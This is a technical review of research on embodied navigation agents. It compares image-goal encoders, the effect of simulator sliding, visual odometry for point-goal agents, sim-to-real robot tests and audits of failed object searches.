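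| Encoder | Success, sliding on | Success, sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding, ResNet9 | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Separate encoding with space-to-depth, ResNet9 | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Separate encoding, ViT | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Channel stacking, ResNet9 | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Channel stacking with space-to-depth, ResNet9 | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| Channel stacking, ViT | 71.1% | 35.3% |
| Cross-attention (DEBiT), reinforcement learning only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
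| Cross-attention (DEBiT), pretrained on pose | 90.5% | 81.7% |

Separate encoding fails with sliding on or off, so moving around obstacles is not its main problem. Channel stacking comes close to DEBiT with sliding on but loses about half its success or more with sliding off, while DEBiT loses only 9 points. Space-to-depth makes no difference with sliding on, but is associated with a lower score for stacking with sliding off.

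Monaci and colleagues conclude that agents trained by reinforcement learning alone do significantly worse in realistic settings than the pretrained agent. Their summary of this result mislabels the realistic setting as "Sliding=True", but the rest of the paper makes clear that sliding is off in that setting.

These results largely explain the earlier disagreement. Monaci and colleagues checked the public code of six navigation projects and found that only FGPrompt's left sliding on. They confirmed this by running it. FGPrompt's high scores therefore came from the easier setting. Those scores are not exactly comparable with the ones in the table, because Sun and colleagues used 30-degree turns and a 500-step limit, while Monaci and colleagues used 10-degree turns and a 1,000-step limit.

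It is less clear which feature of DEBiT makes it successful. The cross-attention network that never succeeded had the same reinforcement learning as the others and lacked only the pretraining, so the ability to compare patches was not enough for this network without pretraining. But DEBiT is also much larger than the stacking networks and has a second encoder. The study did not pretrain a stacking network on pose, so it is unknown how much of the gap pretraining would have closed. The size of the recurrent memory seems to matter little, since DEBiT reached 83.7 percent with sliding off when it had one layer of 512 units instead of two layers of 128.

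### What agents learn by sliding

Monaci and colleagues tested what sliding changes by transferring trained weights between the settings with and without it, using the stacking agent with space-to-depth. Because sliding is a rule about movement, one would expect it to affect how agents get around obstacles, not how they compare pictures.

An agent trained and tested with sliding off, the realistic setting, succeeded in 31.7 percent of episodes. An agent trained with sliding on, which is unrealistic, reached 54.6 percent when tested with it off, without further training. After another 100 million training steps with sliding off, it reached 65.7 percent. The extra steps cannot explain the whole gain, since the second agent had already outperformed the first before those steps.

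The experimenters then transferred only part of the agent trained with sliding. When they kept its memory and policy and trained a new visual encoder, success was 0 percent with the memory and policy frozen and 6.1 percent with all parts free to change. When they kept its visual encoder and trained a new memory and policy, success was 26.4 percent with the encoder frozen and 38.5 percent with it free to change.

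Monaci and colleagues take the 38.5 percent as evidence that training with sliding improves perception. But the gain over 31.7 percent is small, and the agent with the frozen encoder did worse than the one trained without sliding. Transferring everything worked best, so much of what the agent learned must be in its memory and policy or in how they work with the encoder.

The same test on DEBiT, whose pretrained encoder stayed frozen throughout, provides better evidence that perception is involved. The DEBiT agent trained with sliding reached only 59.5 percent when tested without it and 79.6 percent after further training, while the one trained without sliding from the start reached 81.7 percent. If sliding mainly taught agents to explore or plan better, DEBiT should have benefited too, but only the agent that still had to learn to compare pictures did.

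Monaci and colleagues propose that an agent without sliding often gets stuck against walls early in training and rarely completes the last few metres to a goal. Its current view therefore seldom overlaps with the goal picture, so it has few chances to learn how to compare them. An agent that slides gets past the walls and sees many more goals. Monaci and colleagues confirmed that the agents get stuck, but they only conjecture the effect on perception. One could test this directly by turning sliding off and starting many training episodes within sight of the goal. If the explanation is right, this should recover much of the lost performance.

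### Reading relative pose from the encoder

Monaci and colleagues also tested whether the encoders had learned relative pose, although the navigation training did not include pose prediction. They froze each encoder and trained a decoder to predict the translation and rotation between the two pictures, along with the visibility of the goal. For the data, they paired each picture taken along a shortest path through a simulated building with the picture taken at the end of that path, which gave about 68 million pairs. They trained and scored the decoders on pose only for pairs with enough overlap.

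The table shows how often the decoded pose was within 1 metre and 10 degrees of the true pose, and how often within 2 metres and 20 degrees. All the encoders in the table except DEBiT's use ResNet9. The success rates are for the sliding setting in which the agent last trained.

| Encoder | Sliding in training | Within 1 m and 10° | Within 2 m and 20° | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding with space-to-depth | On | 9.0% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
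| Channel stacking | On | 11.4% | 29.3% | 83.2% |
| Channel stacking with space-to-depth | On | 18.4% | 41.6% | 83.6% |
| Channel stacking | Off | 9.8% | 26.9% | 44.6% |
| Channel stacking with space-to-depth | Off | 12.5% | 31.9% | 31.7% |
| Channel stacking with space-to-depth | On, then off | 18.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Cross-attention (DEBiT), pretrained on pose | Frozen encoder | 92.1% | 96.8% | 90.5% on, 81.7% off |

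The best encoder trained by navigation in a single setting reached 18.4 percent. The transferred encoder that later trained with a new memory and policy reached 18.6 percent, practically the same. Monaci and colleagues point out that DEBiT's 92.1 percent is not a fair comparison because its encoder had already been trained to estimate pose from pictures.

Some pose information emerges from navigation training. For comparison, a decoder using the encoder from the failed transfer run, whose agent never reached a goal, gave the correct pose in 5.8 percent of pairs and was correct within the looser limits in 22.9 percent. A decoder can therefore score fairly well under the looser limits even with an encoder that is useless for navigation, probably because typical distances and directions along the paths help it guess.

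Monaci and colleagues report a correlation between pose-decoding accuracy and navigation success across the whole set of agents, but it is loose. With sliding on, separate encoding and plain channel stacking have almost the same decoding accuracy within the looser limits, yet one agent reaches 12.5 percent of its goals and the other 83.2 percent. With sliding off, adding space-to-depth to the stacking network improves decoding, but the agent succeeds less often. The two transferred encoders have similar decoding accuracies, 18.2 and 18.6 percent, but their agents succeed in 65.7 and 38.5 percent of episodes.

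Some of these mismatches may come from the decoders. To keep the decoders about equal in size, the experimenters compressed the features at each position to 192 numbers for ResNet9 with space-to-depth but only 16 without it. The compression to 16 numbers may have hidden some of the pose information in the plain stacking network, so part of the advantage of space-to-depth in the table may come from the decoder.

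The correlation is therefore consistent with agents navigating by relative pose, but it doesn't establish that they do. Nobody altered the pose information in a working encoder to see whether the agent turned the wrong way. Better encoders may improve both scores for other reasons, such as recognising more reliably that two pictures show the same room. Agents may also depend on a much rougher signal than the decoder's strict limits require. An agent that corrects its course at every step can reach a goal using only a signal of whether the lamp should be further left or right, and the 1-metre rule allows it to stop well short of the goal's exact position.

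Monaci and colleagues also tested two encoders to see whether good features are enough without an early comparison of the pictures. The first was the part of DEBiT that encodes each picture separately, without the cross-attention layers that combine them. A modest decoder recovered the correct pose from its features in only 14.8 percent of pairs, even though they had been trained for this purpose. With DINOv2, a large general-purpose image encoder, the pose was correct in 12.9 percent. Most of DEBiT's accuracy therefore depends on the layers that compare the patches.

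### Stopping too early and running out of time

An image-goal episode fails if the agent stops more than 1 metre from the goal or reaches the step limit without stopping. Monaci and colleagues sorted 994 test episodes this way, all run with sliding off. The stacking agent trained with sliding off stopped too early in most episodes. The one trained with sliding on mainly reached the step limit, usually far from the goal, because it got stuck on obstacles it had learned to slide along. More training with sliding off turned many of these failures into successes.

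Early stops are to be expected from an agent that cannot tell whether its view matches the goal picture. The reward may also encourage them. The step penalty adds up to 10 points over all 1,000 steps, as much as the reward for a success, so an agent with little chance of recognising its goal loses less by stopping at once. The study did not test this explanation, but it suggests that an agent may stop early without having mistaken one place for another.

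DEBiT also tended to get stuck when it had trained with sliding on. Its visual encoder was the same in both settings, so good perception alone is not enough for an agent to learn to recover from a collision.

### Little overlap, few matches and look-alike rooms

Sun and colleagues added matched points from a separate matching program to an agent that encodes the goal and current images separately. After 50 million training steps, this raised success from 13.0 to 41.6 percent, while channel stacking reached 78.9 percent. They note that the matching program cannot help when no part of the goal is in view. Stacking may do better partly because the network can learn what to do in that case.

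*NavWAM* (Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts future camera views, actions and a score for progress towards the goal. In one run on a real robot, the goal picture showed a copier. The predicted progress dropped sharply when the copier left the robot's view on a curve, and partly recovered as the robot turned back towards the goal. The robot had not lost that much ground, so the score seems to depend heavily on whether the goal is visible. This is a single example, and the model does not read the score to choose its actions.

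Their robot reached 19 of 24 pictured goals in four indoor environments. In three of the failures it drifted away from the pictured scene, and in the other two it collided with something. Each episode ended automatically when the robot came within 1 metre of the goal, so it did not have to recognise that it had arrived, and these trials cannot show whether early stops would be as common on a robot as in simulation.

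Deng and colleagues describe failed matches in more detail. Their AnyImageNav system first searches for a view similar to the goal picture, then computes the goal camera's pose. It failed in 174 of 1,000 HM3D episodes in which the goals were pictures of particular objects. In 55 of these failures it reached the right area but computed the wrong pose. In 46 it never found a convincing view, and in 34 it got stuck. In another 26 it accepted a false match, mostly where furniture layouts or room decorations repeated. In the remaining 13 it was in the right area but rejected the match, for instance at toilets in confined spaces, where the geometric model found too few reliable matches.

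Reducing the last two groups of failures would require opposite changes to the confidence threshold. Lowering it would recover some of the 13 rejected matches but would also admit more look-alike rooms. When Deng and colleagues moved the threshold in either direction, success fell by 1 to 2 points. Plain walls should produce too few matches, as confined spaces do, and a corridor of identical walls could also produce false matches. The failure counts do not list bare walls separately, so how often they cause failures has not been measured.

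Pictures taken with a different camera create another mismatch. A person may hold a phone higher than the robot's camera, tilt it or use a wider lens, so a lamp photographed from the same spot appears in a different part of the picture or at a different size. Qin and colleagues tested agents on such pictures without retraining them. Success fell from 90.4 to 76.0 percent for FGPrompt's channel stacking and from 91.1 to 83.2 percent for their own agent, RSRNav, which compares regions across positions. When the camera could also tilt up or down by as much as 45 degrees, success fell to 31.2 percent for FGPrompt and 40.2 percent for RSRNav.

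Stacking probably suffers more because it starts by comparing the same positions in both pictures. But the evidence on FGPrompt's other design, which scales and shifts features, is inconsistent. Sun and colleagues found it more robust than stacking when the camera's height, tilt and field of view varied (70.2 percent against 64.6). Qin and colleagues sampled the same ranges and found the opposite (69.2 percent against 76.0). Differences in training may explain this. Qin and colleagues do not compare their agent with sliding on and off, so its advantage may not carry over to the realistic setting.

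### Precision hidden by the 1-metre rule

Under the usual rule, an agent can succeed even if it stops 90 centimetres from the camera's position and faces a wall. This is good enough for finding a room, but a robot that has to pick up the pictured object needs to know where the camera was and which way it pointed. Deng and colleagues therefore measured the final errors in position and heading on Gibson, in a comparison that included REGNav, another learned agent.

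| Agent | Success | SPL | Average position error | Average heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGPrompt, channel stacking | 90.4% | 0.665 | 0.75 m | 13.2° |
| REGNav | 92.9% | 0.671 | 0.50 m | 10.2° |
| AnyImageNav | 93.1% | 0.410 | 0.27 m | 3.4° |

REGNav and AnyImageNav have almost identical success rates, but AnyImageNav's position error is about half as large. Its paths are longer because it needs views from several positions before it can compute a reliable pose. It also receives depth and its exact position, which FGPrompt does not, so the table does not show which method gets more out of a picture alone. Deng and colleagues tried replacing these sensors with models that estimate camera movement from colour images, but the estimates drifted too much over an episode.

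The averages include failed episodes, so it is hard to tell from them how close to the goal a typical successful episode ends. If FGPrompt failed in a tenth of its episodes and ended those 4 metres from the goal, they would add 0.4 metres to its average, more than half of the total. Errors for successful episodes alone would better show how far from the goal agents stop when they meet the 1-metre rule.

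Another reason for caution about the heading errors is that the paper defines them modulo 180 degrees. Taken literally, this counts an agent facing exactly the wrong way as correctly oriented. An older agent in the same comparison reached only 29.2 percent of its goals and ended on average 4.84 metres away, yet its average heading error was 30 degrees. Random headings would average 45 degrees under the literal definition and 90 under the ordinary one. The low figure suggests that the researchers did apply the literal definition, in which case some of the errors are too small.

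A stricter success rule can greatly reduce an agent's measured success rate. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026) tested an earlier drone system, SIGN, in unfamiliar HM3D buildings. It succeeded in 53.0 percent of flights when it had to come within 1 metre and 25 degrees of the goal, but in only 1.1 percent when it had to come within 15 centimetres and 10 degrees and almost stop moving. SIGN cannot change its height, and the looser rule ignored height, so imprecision does not explain the whole drop.

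### Teaching geometry before navigation

Nascivera and colleagues' own small quadrotor reached 82.3 percent of its goals in the same buildings under the strict rule. Its policy receives only the current picture, the goal picture and its previous command. The policy directly controls thrust and rotation without a position or speed sensor, so it has to work out the quadrotor's movement as well as the goal's relative pose.

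The training resembles DEBiT's in teaching geometry first. A teacher policy learns to fly with perfect information about the goal's relative pose and the drone's motion. A visual encoder with cross-attention and a recurrent memory then trains on the teacher's recorded flights to predict these quantities from pictures and past commands. Next, the visual policy learns to imitate the teacher's actions, and finally it improves through reinforcement learning while flying on its own.

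Each step was necessary in this set-up. Reinforcement learning from scratch never got past the easiest level of training flights, and neither did imitation without the visual pretraining. Imitation after pretraining gave 64.8 percent success, and the final reinforcement learning raised this to 82.3 percent. DEBiT also failed without pretraining, in a different task and with a different network. In both cases, reward improved a policy whose encoder could already compare pictures, but a large encoder did not learn to compare them from reward.

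Matched points alone do not provide scale. The past commands help with this because how hard the drone accelerated is evidence of how far it moved. Removing the previous command from the encoder's input raised its prediction error fourfold on new flights, and removing the memory raised it nearly twelvefold.

Tests of a hand-written controller show how much depends on finding the right matches between the current picture and the goal picture. The controller moves the drone so that matched points shift towards their positions in the goal picture. With a standard matching program and a speed limit of 1 metre per second, it reached 40.8 percent of its goals. When the simulator supplied the correct matches, it reached 74.6 percent, although this version also received the depth of the goal picture. Most failures with the matching program were time-outs. In almost all of these, the drone had stopped,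 typically about 5 metres from the goal, because unreliable matches left it without a usable direction.

The learned policy succeeded in 21 of 25 flights on a real quadrotor, without further training, in a room it had not trained in. These flights, like those in simulation, began with the goal partly in view. In simulation, the drone's starting view had to overlap the goal picture by at least 20 percent, the two headings could differ by at most 90 degrees, and the straight line to the goal had to be clear. The drone therefore never had to search for the place in the picture, as an image-goal agent in an unfamiliar house usually must do first.

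## Point-goal agents with uncertain position, in simulation and on robots

The best point-goal agents of 2019, from Wijmans and colleagues' *DD-PPO*, failed about once per thousand episodes in buildings they had not seen. Like the blind agents, they received their exact position at every step, which made it easy to tell when to stop. A robot has no sensor that gives its exact position indoors, so it has to estimate it from its wheels, cameras or laser scanner, all of which make errors.

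*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents that reached 99.6 percent of their goals under ideal conditions reached 0.3 percent in the 2020 Habitat challenge, which removed the position sensor and added realistic noise to images and movements. The noise alone does little harm. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022), an agent trained with noisy depth images and movements but exact position succeeded in 99.8 percent of episodes.

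### How heading errors become position errors

Suppose an agent walks a distance $L$ in a straight line while its heading estimate is wrong by an angle $\delta$. If it updates its position from that heading, its estimate ends up

$$\Delta = 2L \sin(\delta/2)$$

from its true position. For a 10-metre walk and an error of 10 degrees, this is about 1.7 metres, more than eight times the success limit of 0.2 metres. To stay within the limit, the heading error would have to be below about 1.1 degrees, even if the agent measured the distance perfectly.

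The same heading error would do little harm to an agent with exact position readings. It would set off 10 degrees to one side of the goal but update the goal's direction with each new reading, so it would follow a gentle curve only about 1.5 percent longer than the straight line. An agent without position readings can't correct its course.

### Estimating movement from camera images

Visual odometry estimates how a camera has moved by comparing successive images. In *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020), Datta, Maksymets and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to do this with pairs of depth images. After each step, the agent used this estimate to update the goal's egocentric coordinates, which it passed to a separately trained policy. The table compares this method with others under the 0.2-metre limit. For noisy movement,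 it gives results from retrained agents where available.

| Source of the agent's position | Success, exact movement | Success, noisy movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 2.8% |
| Fixed distance and angle for each action | 31.1% | 2.3% |
| Learned visual odometry | 53.5% | 6.0% |
| Landmark map (ORB-SLAM2), with a planned route | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| Exact sensor | 94.8% | 92.4% |

Assuming a fixed distance for each action fails even when movement is exact, because collisions cut some moves short. Despite its 9.9 percent, the agent without any position input came close to the goal, ending on average 1.6 metres away with exact movement. To give credit for such near misses, Datta and colleagues introduced SoftSPL, which replaces the success term in SPL with the share of the initial distance that the agent has covered. The agent without position input had learned to head roughly the right way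 but could not tell where to stop, and it scored 0.73 on SoftSPL, compared with 0.87 for the agent with the exact sensor.

The classical system in the table, ORB-SLAM2, keeps a map of visual landmarks and can correct its position when it sees them again. Datta and colleagues attribute its high success rate under noisy movement, 70 percent, to its route planner, which makes a random move one time in ten and so can free a stuck agent. But random moves don't help an agent stop within 0.2 metres of a goal, so the success rate is evidence that the system's position estimate was often accurate. Its routes were long, and its SPL was only 0.27.

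Zhao and colleagues made visual odometry much more reliable. They trained a separate network for each action, because moving forward and turning produce different errors. They also penalised inconsistent estimates. For example, if a network estimated a 30-degree left turn between two images, it should estimate a 30-degree right turn when given them in reverse order. With these and other changes, success in validation buildings rose from 61 to 81 percent. Their final agent reached 71.7 percent success in the challenge, ahead of a map-building system's 64.5 percent, but the map-building system ended slightly closer to the goal on average (0.70 metres against 0.80).

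Partsey and colleagues then raised the success rate in validation buildings from 64 to 96 percent without changing the navigation policy. They used a larger odometry network that took the agent's action as an input, added mirrored and reversed image pairs to its training data, and averaged its estimates over such pairs during navigation. About half of the improvement came from increasing the training data from 500,000 to 5 million image pairs. The agent reached a 94 percent success rate in the 2021 challenge.

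These scores are not comparable with those in the table. In the challenge, an agent succeeded if it stopped within 0.36 metres of the goal instead of 0.2, which makes the target area more than three times as large. Agents also turned 30 degrees at a time instead of 10, so they needed fewer actions to turn and had fewer chances to add an error.

Small reductions in error per step had a large effect on success. The version with 64 percent success had an average heading error of 0.57 degrees per step, and a version with 88 percent success had an average of 0.28 degrees. If errors of 0.28 degrees all had the same sign, they would add up to 10 degrees after 36 steps. If they were independent and centered on zero, they would partly cancel and typically total about 1.7 degrees. A small constant bias can therefore do more harm than larger random errors.

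### Whether the agent needs a map

Partsey and colleagues conclude that an agent may not need an explicit map, meaning one its designers built in, even under realistic conditions. Their results with exact position are strong evidence that the policy does not need one. Its SPL was 0.80, while a planner with the true floor plan reached only 0.85 because noisy movements pushed it off the shortest path too. The experiment does not show whether the policy formed a map in its recurrent memory.

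Partsey and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still need a map to know where it is. Their odometry network compares only two images at a time, so it cannot recognise a place it passed earlier and correct its position. This matters more on long routes. In Matterport3D, where episodes are longer, the agent succeeded in 94.4 percent of them with exact position and 79.4 percent with visual odometry, a loss of 15 points compared with 4 in Gibson. Also training the odometry network on Matterport3D images raised success to 85.6 percent, so unfamiliar images explain part of the loss. Drift over longer routes probably explains much of the rest.

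### From simulated agents to real robots

Success in simulation may fail to carry over to a robot for reasons other than position errors. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory containing obstacles, loaded the scan into Habitat, and tested nine navigation models in both the room and its digital copy. The robot's wheel and motion sensors had been off by 40 centimetres on average, twice the success limit. The team replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which located the robot to within about 7 centimetres, so drift was unlikely to be the main reason for differences between the robot and the simulation.

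Success in simulation was a poor predictor of success on the robot, with a correlation of only 0.18 across the nine models. Kadian and colleagues attribute the mismatch largely to sliding, which the simulated agents relied on to take shortcuts that the robot could not.

Changing a few simulator settings raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875. Kadian and colleagues searched for settings that maximised the correlation, so these figures may be too optimistic for other models and rooms.

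Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, tested agents on a robot in a furnished 19th-century castle and a modern office building. A standard program supplied the robot's position by comparing its sensor readings with a stored map. An agent trained only in Gibson buildings reached all 11 goals in the castle but only 5 of 10 in the offices. After further training in scans of the two buildings, agents reached 10 of 11 goals in the castle and all 10 in the offices.

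The castle had thick carpets, and the robot there needed many more actions than the simulated agent to cover the same route. In simulation, image noise hardly affected performance, while movement noise reduced it about as much as, or more than, moving to the real building did. There were too few episodes per building for fine comparisons, but the results agree with Partsey and colleagues' finding that noisy images are a minor problem when the agent has a good position estimate.

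### Realistic motion in training

Most of these agents move in separate steps, so a robot they control has to stop after each one. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, ran 262 episodes with a real robot that moves continuously at up to 1 metre per second. The robot has a colour camera and four depth cameras, whose readings form a scan of the distances to surrounding obstacles. Three times a second, the agent chooses one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed.

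The agent receives the goal and two estimates of its own position and speed, all in the start frame. One estimate comes from odometry, which counts wheel turns and drifts over time. The other comes from AMCL, a program that matches laser readings to a stored map. The policy does not take the map as input, but it depends on the map through the AMCL estimate.

The network has to convert the goal into the egocentric frame to use it. Janny and colleagues trained an extra linear output to predict the goal's egocentric position from the agent's memory, with the true position from the simulator as the target. Because this training required the egocentric goal to be linearly decodable from memory, finding it there does not show that navigation rewards alone would produce it. Datta and colleagues had added a similar training task to their agent without a position sensor, but its success rose only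 from 9.9 to 19.2 percent. Learning to predict the goal's position evidently does not make up for poor information about the agent's own movement.

Janny and colleagues compared agents trained in three ways. The first agent learned with the usual four actions. The second had the 28 speed commands, but its simulated speed changed instantly. The third had the same commands and a motion model fitted to the real robot, which takes time to speed up, slow down and settle at a new speed.

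| Motion during training | Success in its own training simulator | Success with realistic simulated motion | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed moves | 91.6% | 29.1% | 0% |
| 28 speeds, instant changes | 98.3% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 28 speeds, realistic changes | 97.6% | 97.6% | 92.5% |

The first two agents failed most simulated episodes with realistic motion, so the appearance of the real building was not their main problem. The 92.5 percent is an average over four runs of 20 episodes, and the robot only had to stop within 1 metre of the goal, compared with 0.2 metres in simulation. The robot result shows that the agent could get around the building, but not that it could stop precisely.

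Realistic motion explains only part of Janny and colleagues' result, since earlier work with the same motion model had reached 40 percent success on a robot. Janny and colleagues also trained for longer, gave the network sines and cosines instead of raw angles, and varied the colour images at test time. Varying the images alone added about 15 points. Agents with four fixed moves can control robots better than the 0 percent result suggests. Sadek and colleagues' agents had the same kind of moves and did much better, using a conventional controller to carry out each one.

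### Sensitivity to odometry and dynamics

The agent could estimate its position by predicting the effect of its last command, by reading its sensors, or by combining the two. Engineers often combine them with a Kalman filter, which predicts the position and then corrects the prediction with a measurement. To find out what the agent relies on, Janny and colleagues disturbed its odometry and the simulated robot's dynamics separately.

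A change in odometry noise and a change in braking have no common unit, so the experimenters expressed both as a distance. For the dynamics, they replayed the same commands with the original and altered motion and averaged the distance between the resulting positions:

$$D = \frac{1}{TK} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_{k,t} - \bar p_{k,t} \rVert.$$

Here $p$ and $\bar p$ are the positions under the two kinds of motion, $K$ is 1,000 command sequences, and $T$ is 15 steps, or about 5 seconds. A value of 0.5 means the two paths are half a metre apart on average. The agent then navigated freely under each disturbance.

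For a given distance, odometry noise reduced success the most. The paper is less clear about how robust the agent was to changed dynamics. A figure caption calls its robustness good, but the main text describes the effect of changes in response time and damping as large and almost comparable to that of odometry noise. In a further experiment, a new policy given the exact motion parameters had a success rate up to 31 points higher under altered dynamics than a policy without them, which suggests that the original agent was not fully robust. The original agent was still much more robust than the agent trained with instant speed changes, and changes in maximum speed affected it less than changes in response time or damping.

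Janny and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the agent learned something like a Kalman filter. Sensitivity to both disturbances is consistent with this, but slower braking could also cause failures in an agent that makes no predictions, for example by carrying it past a doorway. The experiment is stronger evidence that the agent needs good odometry.

### What the robot's memory contributes

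Janny and colleagues decoded the agent's memory into an occupancy map of the 3 by 3 metres around the robot. They trained the decoder in simulated HM3D buildings and tested it in their own building, on memories from both simulated and real episodes. The decoded maps matched the building well, even near doors and glass walls, but were less accurate where the depth cameras could not see. A map this small may mostly reflect the latest scan. They also joined many of these maps into a plan of the building, but they used separate position estimates to place them, so this does not show that the memory held the whole plan at once.

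They also erased the robot's memory at regular intervals. Success was 85 percent with erasure every 30 seconds, 80 percent with every 10 seconds and 75 percent with every 3 seconds. The paper compares these figures with the normal agent's 100 percent on 14 episodes. None of the three rates is possible with 14 episodes, but all of them fit the 20-episode test, on which the normal agent averaged 92.5 percent. The loss from erasing memory every 3 seconds is therefore probably closer to 18 points than to 25. As the experimenters expected, the robot lost track of where it had been and got stuck.

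The experimenters erased even the normal agent's memory once per episode, when the robot was within 2 metres of the goal according to its sensors. Without this step, success was only 40 percent, because the robot tended to stop too early. Each time they erased the memory, they also had to reset the start frame to the robot's current position and recalculate the goal in it. This sets the position readings back to zero and may remove some accumulated drift, so the improvement does not show that the old memory itself was harmful.

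To look for plans in the robot's memory, Janny and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict its future positions from its current memory. Over the next 20 steps, about 6 seconds, the average error was 0.77 metres. Another decoder, which also received the goal and the action just before each predicted position, had an error of 0.44 metres. For all but the first prediction, that action had not yet happened when the memory was recorded, so the lower error partly reflects information from the future. The comparison also lacks a baseline that extrapolates the robot's current speed and direction, so some of the accuracy may come from momentum rather than a plan.

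The last piece of evidence is the value function, an estimate of future reward that the PPO training algorithm learns alongside the policy. In one episode, people blocked a door on the robot's route. The robot tried another way, and the estimate fell below zero as the robot failed to get past some glass panels. The estimate rose sharply when the robot turned back. The memory evidently held enough information to distinguish a hopeless situation from a promising one. But the policy does not use the value estimate to choose actions, so this episode doesn't show that the robot compared two routes. Janny and colleagues report that they found no evidence of correct long-term plans.

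### How point-goal agents fail

The best-documented failure is stopping in the wrong place because of drift. Datta and colleagues show an agent that followed nearly the right route but stopped at the edge of the success area because its estimated path had drifted from its true one. Partsey and colleagues saw similar behaviour in nine runs with a real robot, which avoided obstacles well and covered 92 percent of the distance to the goal on average. Only one run succeeded, which required stopping within 0.36 metres of the goal. Three more ended within 10 centimetres of that limit, and the other five ended between 0.60 and 1.00 metres from the goal. With a limit of 0.70 metres, seven of the nine would have succeeded.

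Janny and colleagues' robot also relies on position estimates to stop. When they replaced the laser-based estimate with one from camera images, the success rate over 14 episodes fell from 100 to 42.9 percent, mainly because the robot did not stop precisely enough. This is surprising because the laser-based estimate had received little weight in their Shapley analysis of the agent's inputs. However, that analysis used different data, and a bad estimate may hurt performance more than a good one improves it.

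The straight-line direction to the goal can also draw agents into dead ends, even when they know their exact position. Wijmans and colleagues found that the *DD-PPO* agent took inefficient paths when the walking distance was much longer than the straight-line distance, although it usually reached the goal. This failure therefore lowers SPL more than success. In Janny and colleagues' building, the two distances differed so much on one route that the robot failed it every time.

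Agents also get stuck on obstacles, for several reasons. Wijmans and colleagues describe a spot in one simulated building that their agent could almost never leave once it entered. A wall was missing from the scan there, and they suggest that a visual encoder designed to handle missing data might help. Agents trained in simulators that let them slide along obstacles get stuck when a collision stops them instead. Janny and colleagues' robot had trouble in narrow passages, where its actions differed from those of a planner with a floor plan, but it did better at doorways.

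The evidence that agents underuse vision is weaker. Sadek and colleagues estimated how strongly the camera images influenced each action by measuring how sensitive the action was to small changes in the image features. Boxes between the robot and its goal had a strong influence while the robot steered around them, but the same boxes had little or none when they were out of its way. The images also mattered when the robot had to find the right place to turn, but they mattered little on straight stretches and when it stopped, since it could decide to stop from the distance reading. This is a sensible way to use a camera, and it becomes a weakness only if the agent ignores visible evidence that its route is blocked.

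Janny and colleagues give an example of this, which they call tunnel vision. Their robot turned into a dead end, although a person could have seen from the starting point that the route was almost certainly blocked. It later turned back and found another way. In their Shapley analysis, colour images contributed much less to success than odometry and the distance scan. The robot evidently used its scan to avoid nearby obstacles but made little use of what its camera showed farther ahead. They do not count how often this happened, so it is unclear how many failures or detours better use of the camera would prevent.

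## Audits of failed searches for named or pictured objects

An audit counts how often agents fail in each way. Researchers sample failed episodes and assign each one a cause, either by watching a replay or by applying numerical rules to the recorded path and images. Audits are especially useful for object goals, because the success rate doesn't show whether an agent looking for a refrigerator never came near one, walked past one, or stopped at a cupboard.

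Audit results give the share of failures due to each cause, for instance 30 percent from poor exploration. Each research team writes its own list of causes, so an episode that one team counts as an exploration failure may count as a recognition failure for another. Averaging the shares across studies would therefore be meaningless.

### Looping, passing the goal and quitting

Ye and colleagues ran two versions of their object-goal agent in Matterport3D for 300 episodes each and hand-labelled the failures, 125 from one and 151 from the other. The first version earned a bonus for entering new areas. The second spent the last fifth of its training acting on a policy that earned reward only for success.

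They also wrote approximate rules for most of their labels. The "cells" in these rules are cubes with sides of 2.5 metres.

| Label | What happens | Approximate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | The agent keeps hitting the same debris | More than 50 collisions before entering two new cells |
| Loop | It goes over the same places again | More than 250 steps, many of them in the same cell, with fewer than 50 collisions |
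| Detection | The goal is in view, but the agent does not respond | At its largest, the goal fills 2 to 10 percent of the image |
| Commitment | It approaches the goal and passes it | Within 200 steps, the goal fills over 10 percent of the image and is less than 1 metre away |
| Last mile | It gets stuck near the goal | The episode ends with the goal in view and less than 1 metre away |
| Open | It explores an area without objects | More than 10 cells entered, fewer than 10 collisions |
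| Quit | It stops although nothing blocks it | Fewer than 250 steps, and none of the rules above applies |
| Explore | It searches steadily but does not find the goal | None of the other labels applies |

Two more labels cover faults in the scans, such as a crack in a wall that lets the agent see the goal. The rules agreed with the hand labels more than 80 percent of the time, so even within one study, up to a fifth of the labels could change with the method.

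The version with the exploration bonus sometimes walked up to its goal and then moved on, probably because it could still earn reward for reaching new areas. The other version rarely did this, but it explored less and often quit with no goal in sight. Ye and colleagues attribute the quitting to the agent's estimate of its future reward, which sometimes fell below zero in difficult episodes. Stopping is worth zero at worst, so training would then favour stopping. They also trained the agent to recall its earlier actions, hoping to stop it from looping, but its performance did not change.

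The simulator supplied the true category of every pixel in this audit, so a "detection" failure means the agent ignored a correctly labelled goal. The first version succeeded in 58.0 percent of episodes with true labels, but in only 30.8 percent with labels that a separate network predicted from camera images. The audit therefore leaves out a large part of the failures a robot would have.

### A hundred failures in HM3D

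Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, audited an agent that had to recognise objects itself. They trained it in 122 synthetic houses and then in HM3D scans. In new HM3D buildings, it found 48 percent of its goals, which came from six categories. The researchers then randomly sampled 100 of its failures.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Does not explore the part of the house with the goal, often because it keeps returning to the same area | 33% |
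| Stops in front of the wrong object | 19% |
| Starts on a floor without the goal | 14% |
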